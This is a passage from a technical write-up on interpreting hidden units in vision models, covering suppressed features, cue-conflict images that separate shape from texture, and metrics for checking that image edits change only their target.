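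Goh and colleagues found more meaning in CLIP's negative activations, with many units most strongly suppressed by what could loosely be called their opposite. One unit responded most to Donald Trump and had strongly negative activations on images related to black and gay rights. The original sample included only four such images, so they collected ten more on each topic from the web without first looking at their activations. These also gave activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. This is a good check on a small sample, but the images differ in many ways, so inserting a rainbow flag into a photograph of Trump would test the suppression more directly.

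For *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of macaques and mice. They trained digital twins of the neurons and used them to predict responses to as many as 1.2 million photographs. Many neurons fired steadily even when the animal saw a plain grey screen. For a single neuron, one visual feature raised firing above this baseline and a different one lowered it. The images that suppressed a neuron resembled one another about as much as the images that excited it.

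Most of this evidence comes from the models' predictions. To check them, Karantzas and colleagues took the test image with the weakest predicted response for each neuron and looked up the recorded response. In neurons with a raised baseline, the recorded response was below that baseline. In neurons that were nearly silent at baseline, these images were spread almost evenly across the recorded responses, because the neurons' activity could hardly fall any further.

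*Letting the neural code speak* tested whether words can describe the features that suppress a neuron. Among V4 neurons with a raised baseline, images generated from the descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile of their responses, compared with 13.3% for random images. In V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, the figures were 56.6% and 23.5%. V1 neurons are suppressed by details such as the exact spacing and angle of lines, which are hard to describe in words or request from an image editor.

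## Setting shape against texture in one image

A unit labelled "elephant" may respond to the outline of an elephant or only to grey, wrinkled skin. In both cases, removing the elephant from a photograph lowers the activation and pasting one in raises it, because these edits change the shape and the skin together. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change one property and keep the other. A *cue-conflict image* does this by combining the shape of one class with the texture of another, for example by replacing a cat's fur with elephant skin while keeping the cat's shape.

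Researchers have mostly shown these images to whole classifiers to see whether a network labels each one "cat" or "elephant". Later studies dispute much of the usual interpretation of the well-known early results. Only a few studies look at hidden units.

### How style transfer makes the image

The usual tool is neural style transfer, a method by Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge. It takes shape from a content image and texture from a style image. It runs both, along with the image it is generating, through a trained classifier and compares the generated image with each. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) uses VGG-19 as the classifier.

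To preserve the shape, the method compares activations position by position. *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) gives this content loss, for one layer, as

L_content = (1 / NM) · Σ (Fᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)²

Here Fᵢⱼ is the activation of channel i at position j for the new picture, Pᵢⱼ is the corresponding activation for the content image, N is the number of channels, and M is the number of positions. The loss is small only if the same features appear in the same places in both images.

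A texture needs a description that ignores place, since elephant skin is elephant skin wherever it is in the picture. The method uses the Gram matrix, which has one entry for every pair of channels:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ · Fⱼₖ

The sum runs over all positions k. An entry is large if the two channels tend to be active at the same positions. Suppose one channel responds to wrinkles and has the values 2, 0, 1, 0 at four positions, and another responds to grey and has the values 1, 0, 3, 0. Their entry is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. If rearranging the picture changes the values to 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0, 3, 0, 1, the entry is still 5. The matrix records that wrinkles and grey occur together but not where.

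The style loss compares the Gram matrix G of the new picture with the matrix A of the style image, and adds up the differences over several layers:

L_style = Σ (over layers) (1 / N²M²) · Σ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

The picture starts as random noise, and an optimiser changes its pixels to minimise α · L_content + β · L_style, where α and β weight the two losses. The content loss uses one layer in VGG-19's fourth block, and the style loss uses the first layer of each of the five blocks.

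A weakness of this definition of texture is that it may include an object's shape. By the receptive-field formula, one position in the last style layer covers a region up to 156 pixels wide, which can hold a whole clock face in a 224-pixel image.

### What people and networks answered

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known set of these images. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 classes such as cat, bottle and truck. For animals, the textures were mostly patches of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, they used pictures of many copies side by side, such as a shelf of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape class and a texture class,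 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the two classes are the same, so shape and texture conflict in the other 1,200.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 16 classes, with no hint about shape or texture. The networks classified the same images. The score is the *shape-bias ratio*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Among answers that named the class of either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, did so 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16) of the time. Other participants still mostly named shapes when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shapes and name the textures.

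Geirhos and colleagues chose style transfer because simpler pictures gave results that were hard to interpret. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but these, like blanked-out images, look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on. As a check, the group also set shape against texture without style transfer, by cutting object silhouettes out of texture pictures. People again favoured shape, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with style transfer.

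They then tested whether the preference for texture came from the training data. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs brought it back to 76.7%.

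Training can increase a network's shape bias without repainted images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 on photographs with distorted colours, blur, noise and less aggressive cropping. Its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They found that training on random crops, which often show only part of an object, pushes networks towards texture.

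### Problems with the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment's design favoured its result. The texture in these images includes colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer also covers the background, so a picture of an airplane made of clocks has clocks across the whole sky, and a network that adds up local evidence receives far more for the clock than for the airplane. The people in the study answered by clicking on small icons showing the objects' shapes, which may have nudged them towards shape answers.

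Hermann and colleagues note that even people who tried to name the texture were right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. They also point out that the images depend on the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so the images aren't independent of the kind of network being tested.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured these faults in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They compared how well networks recognised each class in cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. If the cue-conflict images showed shape cleanly, networks should find the same classes easy in all three. Across classes, accuracy on the cue-conflict shapes correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the images preserve local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the textures also correlated to some degree with accuracy on the shape drawings,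 which suggests that shape had leaked into the texture.

The style-transfer procedure also doesn't ensure that shape and texture are equally recognisable in every image. In one image of a keyboard with elephant texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable. If a network labels this image "elephant", the label doesn't reflect a preference for texture over shape, because the image contains hardly any shape information.

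### What the ratio hides

A network that recognises almost nothing can have the same shape-bias ratio as one that recognises both properties well. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

This happens with real networks too. Hermann and colleagues reported how often each network named the shape and how often it named the texture, as well as the shape bias calculated from those rates. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 13.5% of the images and the texture in 48.2%. A ResNet-50 that learned its features by predicting how far an image had been rotated named the shape in 14.2% and the texture in 29.8%. Its shape bias was higher, at 32.3% compared with 21.9%, almost entirely because it named the texture less often.

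The ratio also depends on which answers a network may give. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto their 16 categories, which excludes most of the network's possible answers. If a network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and rabbit isn't among the 16, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that under this rule, convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. About three quarters of the answers then named neither, and the ratio is calculated only from the rest.

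### Suppressing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one property at a time instead of setting shape against texture. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the 16 classes. To weaken shape, they cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall layout, and a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts as well. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and to weaken colour, they converted the picture to greyscale. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph, and this time they answered by clicking on words.

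The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Layout broken | Parts broken | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
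| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 lost more accuracy when an image's tiles were shuffled than when its texture was removed. A network that relied mainly on texture should do the reverse, because shuffled tiles still contain texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't inherently biased towards texture and rely mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. Better training reduced this reliance in ResNet-50 but not in every network. A version of EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. For ResNet-50, 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Exceptions included corn, zebra and stone wall.

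The size of the gap is less certain than its direction because the edits weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from removing more shape than texture. Shuffling also adds a grid of straight edges, and the group acknowledges that such artefacts can affect a network by themselves. They report similar patterns with other filters and with rotated tiles.

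When they repeated the test in other fields, networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs lost the most from smoothing the texture, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. A result from ImageNet photographs therefore doesn't predict which property matters in a network trained on other kinds of images.

### Clean outlines and clean patches

Kim and colleagues also studied preference between shape and texture, but with new images. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglass and iPod, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, by texture. Each image shows only shape or only texture. For a shape image, they cut out the object, blurred its inside and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, they rearranged patches taken from inside the object, so that none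 included its border.

Sixty-six people classified these images, and 22 people named both the shape and the texture in the older ones. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| | Older cue-conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Shape named correctly | 78% | 99% |
| Texture named correctly | 42% | 87% |
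| Agreement on shape (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on texture (kappa) | 0.29 | 0.80 |

People mostly couldn't say what the texture in the older images was, so a network's failure to name it wouldn't mean much either.

REFINED-BIAS also replaces the count of correct answers with a score that uses the network's full ranking of the 1,000 classes:

sensitivity = (1/n) · Σ 1/rank

where rank is the position of the correct class in the network's list and n is the number of images. If the correct class comes first, second and fourth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. Shape and texture each get their own score, so a network can be good at both or at neither.

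The table lists these scores alongside the older ratio for four versions of ResNet-50 and for CMT-B, a newer network that combines convolution with attention. Adversarial training means training on images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Older shape-bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted images, then fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
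| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 30% |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest ratio and the lowest shape sensitivity. The modern training recipe made ResNet-50 much better at recognising outlines but hardly changed its ratio.

Newer networks usually do better with outlines. Kim and colleagues tested six large vision transformers, three from OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and three from DINOv2 (an earlier relative of DINOv3). All six favoured shape on REFINED-BIAS, but the OpenCLIP networks showed no consistent preference on the older images. The REFINED-BIAS result fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that CLIP came closest to people. The older images gave another misleading result when a network was compressed by storing its numbers less precisely. Its shape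 bias rose with compression, although its sensitivity to both shape and texture fell.

REFINED-BIAS takes its shape images and texture images from different classes, so it compares hourglasses with strawberries and never sets an object's shape against its own texture. The results also depend heavily on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated a test on classes without a distinctive shape or texture, training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape no longer produced a significant shift towards it. White contours on black also look very different from ordinary photographs, although convolutional networks still classified 46% of them correctly.

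The benchmark's designers assumed that adversarial training should favour neither shape nor texture. When the benchmark showed no shift, they counted this as part of the evidence that it was accurate. But *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) cites several studies that link adversarial robustness to greater reliance on shape. If those studies are right, the benchmark missed a real effect.

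Kim and colleagues object that Burgert's approach doesn't fully account for fine, low-level texture and that it still reports ratios. The first objection is serious, since the smoothing filter left half of the texture in place. The second is weaker, because Burgert's group divides by accuracy on the original photographs, which it publishes and which was above 85% for every network. Kim and colleagues also report that, on networks trained specifically to use shape, Burgert's measure and another alternative showed either no shift or a shift towards texture. The two groups agree that the standard ResNet-50 doesn't depend strongly on texture.

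### How many units carry shape

All of these results describe a network's answers. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) used style transfer to study its internal layers. They repainted photographs from PASCAL VOC, a set of pictures with labelled objects, each in the same five textures. They then paired the images either by shape, using the same photograph in two textures, or by texture, using photographs of different classes in the same texture.

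If a unit responds to shape, its activations on the two images in a shape pair should rise and fall together across pairs. Islam and colleagues therefore computed the correlation ρ between each unit's two activations, once over shape pairs and once over texture pairs. If a unit's activations are normally distributed, −½ · log(1 − ρ²) is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two activations.

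The correlations were used to estimate the number of units for each property. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units, an estimated 349 were assigned to shape, 692 to texture and the rest to neither. After training on repainted images, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture. A BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that sees only small patches, had 276 shape units and 841 texture units when the patches were 9 pixels wide. From the first to the fifth stage of the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of shape units rose from 12.5% to 17.0%, while the share of texture units fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. Training on repainted images changed only the last two stages appreciably.

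These are not counts of units that anyone could point to. Oliveira and colleagues write out the formula, in which ρ_shape and ρ_texture are averages over all units in the layer:

share for shape = e^ρ_shape / (e^ρ_shape + e^ρ_texture + e)

The last term stands for everything else. If both average correlations are zero, the formula still assigns 21% of the layer to shape, or 434 of 2,048 units, which is more than the 349 in the ordinary ResNet-50. Assuming that Islam's group scaled its scores the same way, 349 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.06. A slightly negative value is possible because the two images in a shape pair always have different textures. With only five textures, a unit that responds to texture alone gets a correlation of about −0.25 across shape pairs. The estimates are useful for comparing networks, but they don't show that 349 particular units respond to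 shape.

Oliveira and colleagues applied the method to 624 networks. Among units assigned to shape or texture, the share assigned to shape ranged from about 35% to 55%. This share correlated with the shape-bias ratio of the network's answers at r = 0.66, which accounts for less than half of the variation. Networks with more shape units had fewer texture units, at a rate of about one for one (r = −0.91). The researchers interpret this as a trade-off, but some of it follows from the formula, which requires the shares to add up to 100%.

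### Shape that the units carry and the answer ignores

Hermann and colleagues tested whether networks that classify by texture also contain information about shape. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 and, for each network, trained two linear classifiers on the activations of one layer, one to identify the shape in cue-conflict images and the other to identify the texture. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. The answers of AlexNet itself, trained with the same type of cropping, matched the shape in only 19.3% and the texture in 32.1%. For ResNet-50, the classifiers identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%, while the network's own answers matched the shape in 16.3% and the texture in 41.1%.

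The gap is partly due to the extra training, since the linear classifiers learned from cue-conflict images, which the networks had never seen. But the classifiers could not have identified the shape unless the activations contained information about it. Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers, which suggests that the network discards some of this information before it classifies the image.

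A network's shape bias depends on how it weights its units as well as on what they respond to. Suppose a toy network has one unit for cat outlines and one for elephant skin, and their activations on an image of a cat in elephant skin are 3 and 4. The score for "cat" is the outline unit's activation and the score for "elephant" is the skin unit's, so the network answers "elephant". Its shape bias on such images is 0%, although half of its units respond to shape. Doubling the weight on the outline unit changes the scores to 6 and 4 and the shape bias to 100%, without changing either unit.

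A network that labels an image by its shape may not have units that represent the whole shape. Islam and colleagues describe a network, trained on repainted images, that correctly labeled a picture "bird" by its shape. When they trained a small extra network to recover the bird's silhouette from the activations, it recovered only part of the silhouette.

Hermann's result also doesn't show that any single unit is a shape detector. A linear classifier combines the outputs of all the units in a layer, and the information about shape may be spread across so many of them that none is a shape detector on its own.

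### Testing one unit with these images

Testing how much shape and texture each change a unit's activation, and whether the unit needs both, takes four kinds of image. For an "elephant" unit, these are elephant shape with elephant texture, elephant shape with another texture, another shape with elephant texture, and neither. All four should be made by style transfer, so that the tool's own effect is the same in each. None of the studies above ran this test on individual units, but Geirhos's set already contains the images. It has 5 with both elephant shape and elephant texture, 75 with only the shape, 75 with only the texture, and 1,125 with neither. The 5 come from the 80 images whose shape and texture match, which the shape-bias ratio leaves out.

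If a_both, a_shape, a_texture and a_neither are the unit's average activations on the four kinds, then

shape effect = ½ · [(a_both − a_texture) + (a_shape − a_neither)]

texture effect = ½ · [(a_both − a_shape) + (a_texture − a_neither)]

interaction = a_both − a_shape − a_texture + a_neither

The interaction is large if the unit responds strongly only when shape and texture occur together. The activations below are invented.

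| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant shape, elephant texture | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Elephant shape, other texture | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Other shape, elephant texture | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Shape effect** | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| **Texture effect** | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| **Interaction** | 0.0 | 4.8 |

Unit A responds mainly to elephant skin, so "elephant" is the wrong label for it. Unit B responds to elephants and needs both the shape and the skin. A researcher who used only the conflict images would see activations of 0.8 and 0.9 for unit B and might conclude that it has nothing to do with elephants. Expressing unit B's shape and texture effects as a ratio would give 49% shape and hide the interaction between them.

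A hidden unit doesn't choose from a list of permitted answers, so it avoids the problem caused by such a list, but the other problems remain. Averaging a channel's activations over its spatial grid combines weak responses from the whole image, so it exaggerates the effect of a texture that also covers the background. Limiting the texture to the object avoids this, and reporting the maximum activation as well as the average shows whether the exaggeration matters.

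People should also check, without seeing the activations, that both the shape and the texture are recognisable in each image, since a unit can't respond to an elephant outline that has vanished. If the images were made with VGG-19, the unit should come from a different network. The optimiser adjusts each image to reproduce VGG-19's activations and Gram matrices, so the responses of that network's channels partly reflect the editing.

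## Checking that an edit changed only what it should

An edit can fail by leaving the concept in the picture, which can make a correct hypothesis look wrong, or by changing something else, which can make a wrong hypothesis look right. These failures need separate checks. *Edit locality* is the degree to which an edit leaves everything except its target unchanged, so an editor that returns the photograph untouched has perfect edit locality even though it hasn't removed the concept.

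### Checking the target

The simplest check is to run an object detector on the edited image. *EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to measure how well 16 image editors follow instructions. A removal passes if the detector, Grounding DINO, no longer finds the object. For changes of colour or material, a vision-language model compares crops of the object before and after the edit. The method matched 81.3% of 4,576 human judgements of whether an edit had followed its instruction, compared with 75.2% for a vision-language model without the detector. People agreed with each other 85.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the vision-language model did badly on removals because it reported objects that were no longer there.

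Questions about the edited image can check both the target and its surroundings. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images that differ only in whether they break a safety policy. For each edit, a language model wrote about five yes-or-no questions, some about facts that should have changed and some about facts that should not. For an edit to a bow tie, the questions might be "Is the man wearing a bow tie?" and "Is there a lamp behind him?" The edit passed only if GPT-4o, looking at the edited image, gave the expected answer to every question. This check rejected 72% of the edits made by FLUX Kontext, a 2025 image editor. People then rejected 23% of the rest, so about 22% of the edits passed both checks.

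Vision-language models often misjudge small changes. *DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro often disagreed with people about edits to small objects. Agreement improved when the model was given a crop around a box that a person had drawn. *CoCoEdit* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision-language model gave the same score to edits that left a person in different postures. A researcher should therefore enlarge the region around the bow tie before asking a model or a person about it. A detector may also miss a half-erased tie that still activates the unit.

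### Measuring changes outside the target

To measure edit locality, a program outlines the target and compares the two images everywhere outside that mask. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-GRPO*, count the pixels that barely changed:

unchanged share = (pixels with |ΔR| + |ΔG| + |ΔB| < 20) / N

Here ΔR, ΔG and ΔB are the changes in a pixel's red, green and blue values, each on a scale of 0 to 255, and N is the number of pixels outside the mask. The mean squared error uses the size of every change, and PSNR expresses it in decibels:

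MSE = (1 / 3N) · Σ (ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²)

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, usually in greyscale, and averages the results:

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2σₓₓ′ + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

In each window, μ and μ′ are the mean brightness before and after the edit, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations, and σₓₓ′ is the covariance. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5, keep the formula stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1.

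These measures can disagree. Suppose a window shows grey patterned wallpaper with a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. One edit makes it 10 levels brighter, and another replaces the pattern with flat grey.

| Change to the wallpaper | Unchanged share | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels brighter | 0% | 100 | 0.995 |
| Pattern wiped out | about 50% | 100 | 0.37 |

An edit that brightens an image can have the same mean squared error as one that removes a fine pattern. SSIM barely changes with the brightening, while the share of unchanged pixels makes the brightening look worse than the loss of the pattern. A unit that responds to fine patterns would be affected far more by losing the pattern, so it is worth reporting several measures.

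LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, compares the images inside a trained network such as VGG:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / Pₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (Fₗₚ − F′ₗₚ)‖²

Fₗₚ and F′ₗₚ are the original and edited images' activations across all channels in layer l at position p, each scaled to length 1. Pₗ is the number of positions, and the weights wₗ come from people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0.

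All the pixel measures react strongly if an object shifts slightly, even if it looks the same. Chen and colleagues therefore compare features from DINOv3, computed separately for the background and for each object that should have stayed the same:

consistency = ½ · (background similarity + mean similarity of the unchanged objects)

Scoring objects separately also prevents a large background from hiding a local failure. If an editor removes the bow tie and also a brooch that covers 0.5% of the picture, losing the brooch lowers the unchanged share by at most half a percentage point.

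The result also depends on the mask. If the mask covers only the original bow tie and the edit replaces it with a long necktie, much of the necktie lies outside the mask and would count as an unintended change. Xu and colleagues avoid this by outlining the target in both images and combining the outlines. They discard images whose mask covers less than 1% of the picture, because that usually means the segmentation model failed. Many bow ties are that small, so in a unit test a person should check the mask instead of discarding the image. The mask should also cover the object's shadow.

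### A complete check

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, combined a detector with pixel measures to check edits automatically. They were studying whether vision-language models explain their answers honestly. They asked a model a question about an image and had it explain its answer, edited the evidence it cited, and asked again. If a model says that a sport is rugby because the ball is oval, for example, they replace the ball with a round one. Each edited image first has to pass this check:

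1. A language model reads the editing instruction and extracts the type of edit and the target object.
2. A detector, Moondream3, finds the object, and SAM 2 outlines it. For an addition, they use the edited image, because the object exists only there. Otherwise they use the original.
3. The program enlarges the outline slightly to give the mask M.
4. To allow for small shifts, the program matches distinctive points in the two images, estimates how far each pixel has moved, and warps the edited image back into line with the original.
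5. A pixel counts as changed if its colour and the strength of nearby edges differ by more than a threshold, or if the SSIM around it falls below another threshold.
6. The program calculates the share of changed pixels inside and outside the mask:

r_in = changed pixels inside M / all pixels inside M

r_out = changed pixels outside M / all pixels outside M

An edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%. If it fails, the editor gets one more try, and about 20% of the failed edits passed on that second try. Ding and colleagues exclude the rest from scoring.

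Two people judged whether 128 edits were valid. The automatic check matched one person's judgments on 115 edits and the other's on 122, while the two people agreed on 111. The check is therefore about as reliable as a person at judging whether an edit did roughly what the instruction asked.

The thresholds are too lenient for testing a hidden unit. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels and the mask around a bow tie covers 2,000 of them. An edit could change 28,000 pixels outside the mask, 14 times the area of the tie, and still pass. An edit that only changed the tie's colour would also pass, because inside the mask the check only requires that enough pixels change. The check has to be combined with a test that the bow tie is gone, and the limit on changes outside the mask should be much stricter.

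Aligning the original and edited images shows whether the editor preserved the scene, but the vision model receives the edited image unaligned, so a shift could itself change the unit's activation. If the whole picture has moved by three pixels, the researcher can shift the original by three pixels and measure how much that alone changes the activation.

### How well editors preserve the rest of the image

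Xu et al. and Wu et al. both tested two 2025 editors, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, on GEdit-Bench, a set of photographs with editing instructions. Both scored only the area outside the masks. Xu et al. made their masks automatically, while Wu et al. enlarged theirs and corrected the wrong ones by hand.

| Editor | PSNR, automatic masks | SSIM, automatic masks | PSNR, corrected masks | SSIM, corrected masks |
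|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 22.4 dB | 0.639 | 24.2 dB | 0.825 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 21.6 dB | 0.616 | 19.5 dB | 0.662 |

These PSNR values correspond to typical errors of 16 to 27 brightness levels out of 255, so the editors changed the background considerably. By Xu's measure, only about 57% of the pixels outside the mask stayed nearly unchanged with either editor. The gap between the editors is less than 1 decibel in one study and almost 5 in the other. The two groups also excluded different types of edit, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

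Editors that follow instructions better often preserve less of the rest of the image. In Wu's study, Qwen-Image-Edit scored 7.56 for editing quality and FLUX.1 Kontext scored 6.29, but FLUX.1 Kontext had the higher PSNR. Edit-R1, a training method that rewards the whole edited image, raised FLUX.1 Kontext's editing score to 7.11 but lowered its PSNR from 24.2 to 19.0 decibels. Wu's method, which also rewards similarity outside the mask, raised the editing score to 6.94 and the PSNR to 25.3 decibels. The editor with the highest editing score may therefore not be the best one for testing a unit.

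Chen and colleagues tested more editors, using 572 photographs and three successive edits. The table gives the share of first edits that followed the instruction and the consistency scores after one and three edits. The dates come from the study.

| Editor | Date | First instruction followed | Consistency after one edit | Consistency after three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | December 2023 | 37.4% | 76.9 | 60.3 |
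| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | June 2025 | 60.0% | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | July 2025 | 73.1% | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | August 2025 | 72.9% | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | December 2025 | 75.2% | 94.5 | 88.5 |
| FLUX.2-max | December 2025 | 75.6% | 92.9 | 85.8 |
| Nano Banana 2 | March 2026 | 73.9% | 93.5 | 88.6 |

InstructPix2Pix, the editor that MAIA used, came last on all three measures. Newer editors are much better, but about a quarter of their first edits didn't follow the instruction. Consistency is a similarity between features, so a score of 95 doesn't mean that 95% of the image stayed the same. It can miss a change in the overall look. Nano Banana 2 scored 93.5 for consistency after one edit, but its edits shifted a model's estimate of how attractive people would find the picture by 2.21 points. GPT-Image-1.5 shifted it by only 0.22.

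*From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures. A vision-language model scored how well each edit preserved what should stay the same, from 0 to 5, using a checklist written for each task. On single-image edits, HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct-Distil scored 4.18, Seedream-5.0-Pro 4.08, GPT-Image-2 4.05, Nano-Banana-Pro 3.75 and FLUX.2 [dev] 3.34. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, the version that Zaigrajew and colleagues used to check LINE's labels, scored 3.57. The instructions were long and often asked for several changes, so the models may score higher on a simple removal.

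He and colleagues also found serious local failures in edits with good overall scores. GPT-Image-2 had the highest overall score on single-image edits, but of its 644 edits that scored at least 4 overall, 315 (48.9%) failed badly on at least one checklist item. Average scores therefore can't replace checking each edit pair.

Hong and colleagues tested ten editors on 1,889 edits, mostly to objects covering less than 1% of the picture. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 49 out of 100 for following the instruction. GPT-Image-1 scored higher than the open model Bagel-Think for following instructions (45 against 36) but much lower for preserving the rest of the image (35 against 86). They explain that when GPT-Image-1 couldn't find the target, it tended to change something else, while Bagel-Think tended to leave the picture alone. When testing a unit, an untouched picture is the better failure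 because it is easier to spot.

The same group made correct reference images by cutting out a region around the object, editing only that region, and putting it back. Everything outside the region stays identical, so this method is useful for removing a small bow tie. If the region is too tight, the editor lacks context and leaves visible borders, so the group left much more room around small objects than around large ones.

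**Repeated edits.** Side effects accumulate when an editor works on its own output. Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026), in *ACEdit*, applied ten successive edits to real photographs with FLUX.2-klein-9B. In the background, away from the edited objects, the LPIPS distance from the original reached 0.351. Training the editor on long sequences of its own edits reduced this to 0.254. In the examples they showed where most of the instructions were "keep the image as is", the editor without this training still gradually lost fine texture and developed a strong colour shift. When testing a unit, every removal and control edit should therefore start from the original photograph, and if a removal takes two steps, its control should too.

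### Changes that people don't notice

A unit may react to a change too slight for people to notice. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01. If an editor makes every pixel 2 levels brighter, the unit's activation rises by 0.01 · 2 · 10,000 = 200. If the editor instead moves each pixel up or down by 2 levels at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the activation typically moves by about 0.01 · 2 · √10,000 = 2. Both edits have a PSNR of 42 decibels and would be hard to see. Hidden units are more complicated than this sum, but a slight uniform colour shift, which image editors often cause, can add up in the same way.

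A change that is obvious to people can also make little difference to the model. Helbling and colleagues compared the encodings of their image pairs in the image encoder of LLaVA 1.5, one of the vision-language models they tested. The two images in an edited pair had more similar encodings than the closest safe and unsafe images from an existing dataset. LLaVA 1.5 also made more errors on pairs whose encodings were more similar.

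The distance between the two images should therefore also be measured in the tested model, for example by using the LPIPS formula with that model's activations in place of VGG's. This works best in early layers, where each position depends on only a small part of the picture. In deep layers, positions outside the mask also respond to the bow tie, so a large distance there may just mean that the edit worked.

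For a deep unit, a composite image can separate the two effects. It takes the bow tie from the original and everything else from the edited image:

x_bg = M · x + (1 − M) · x′

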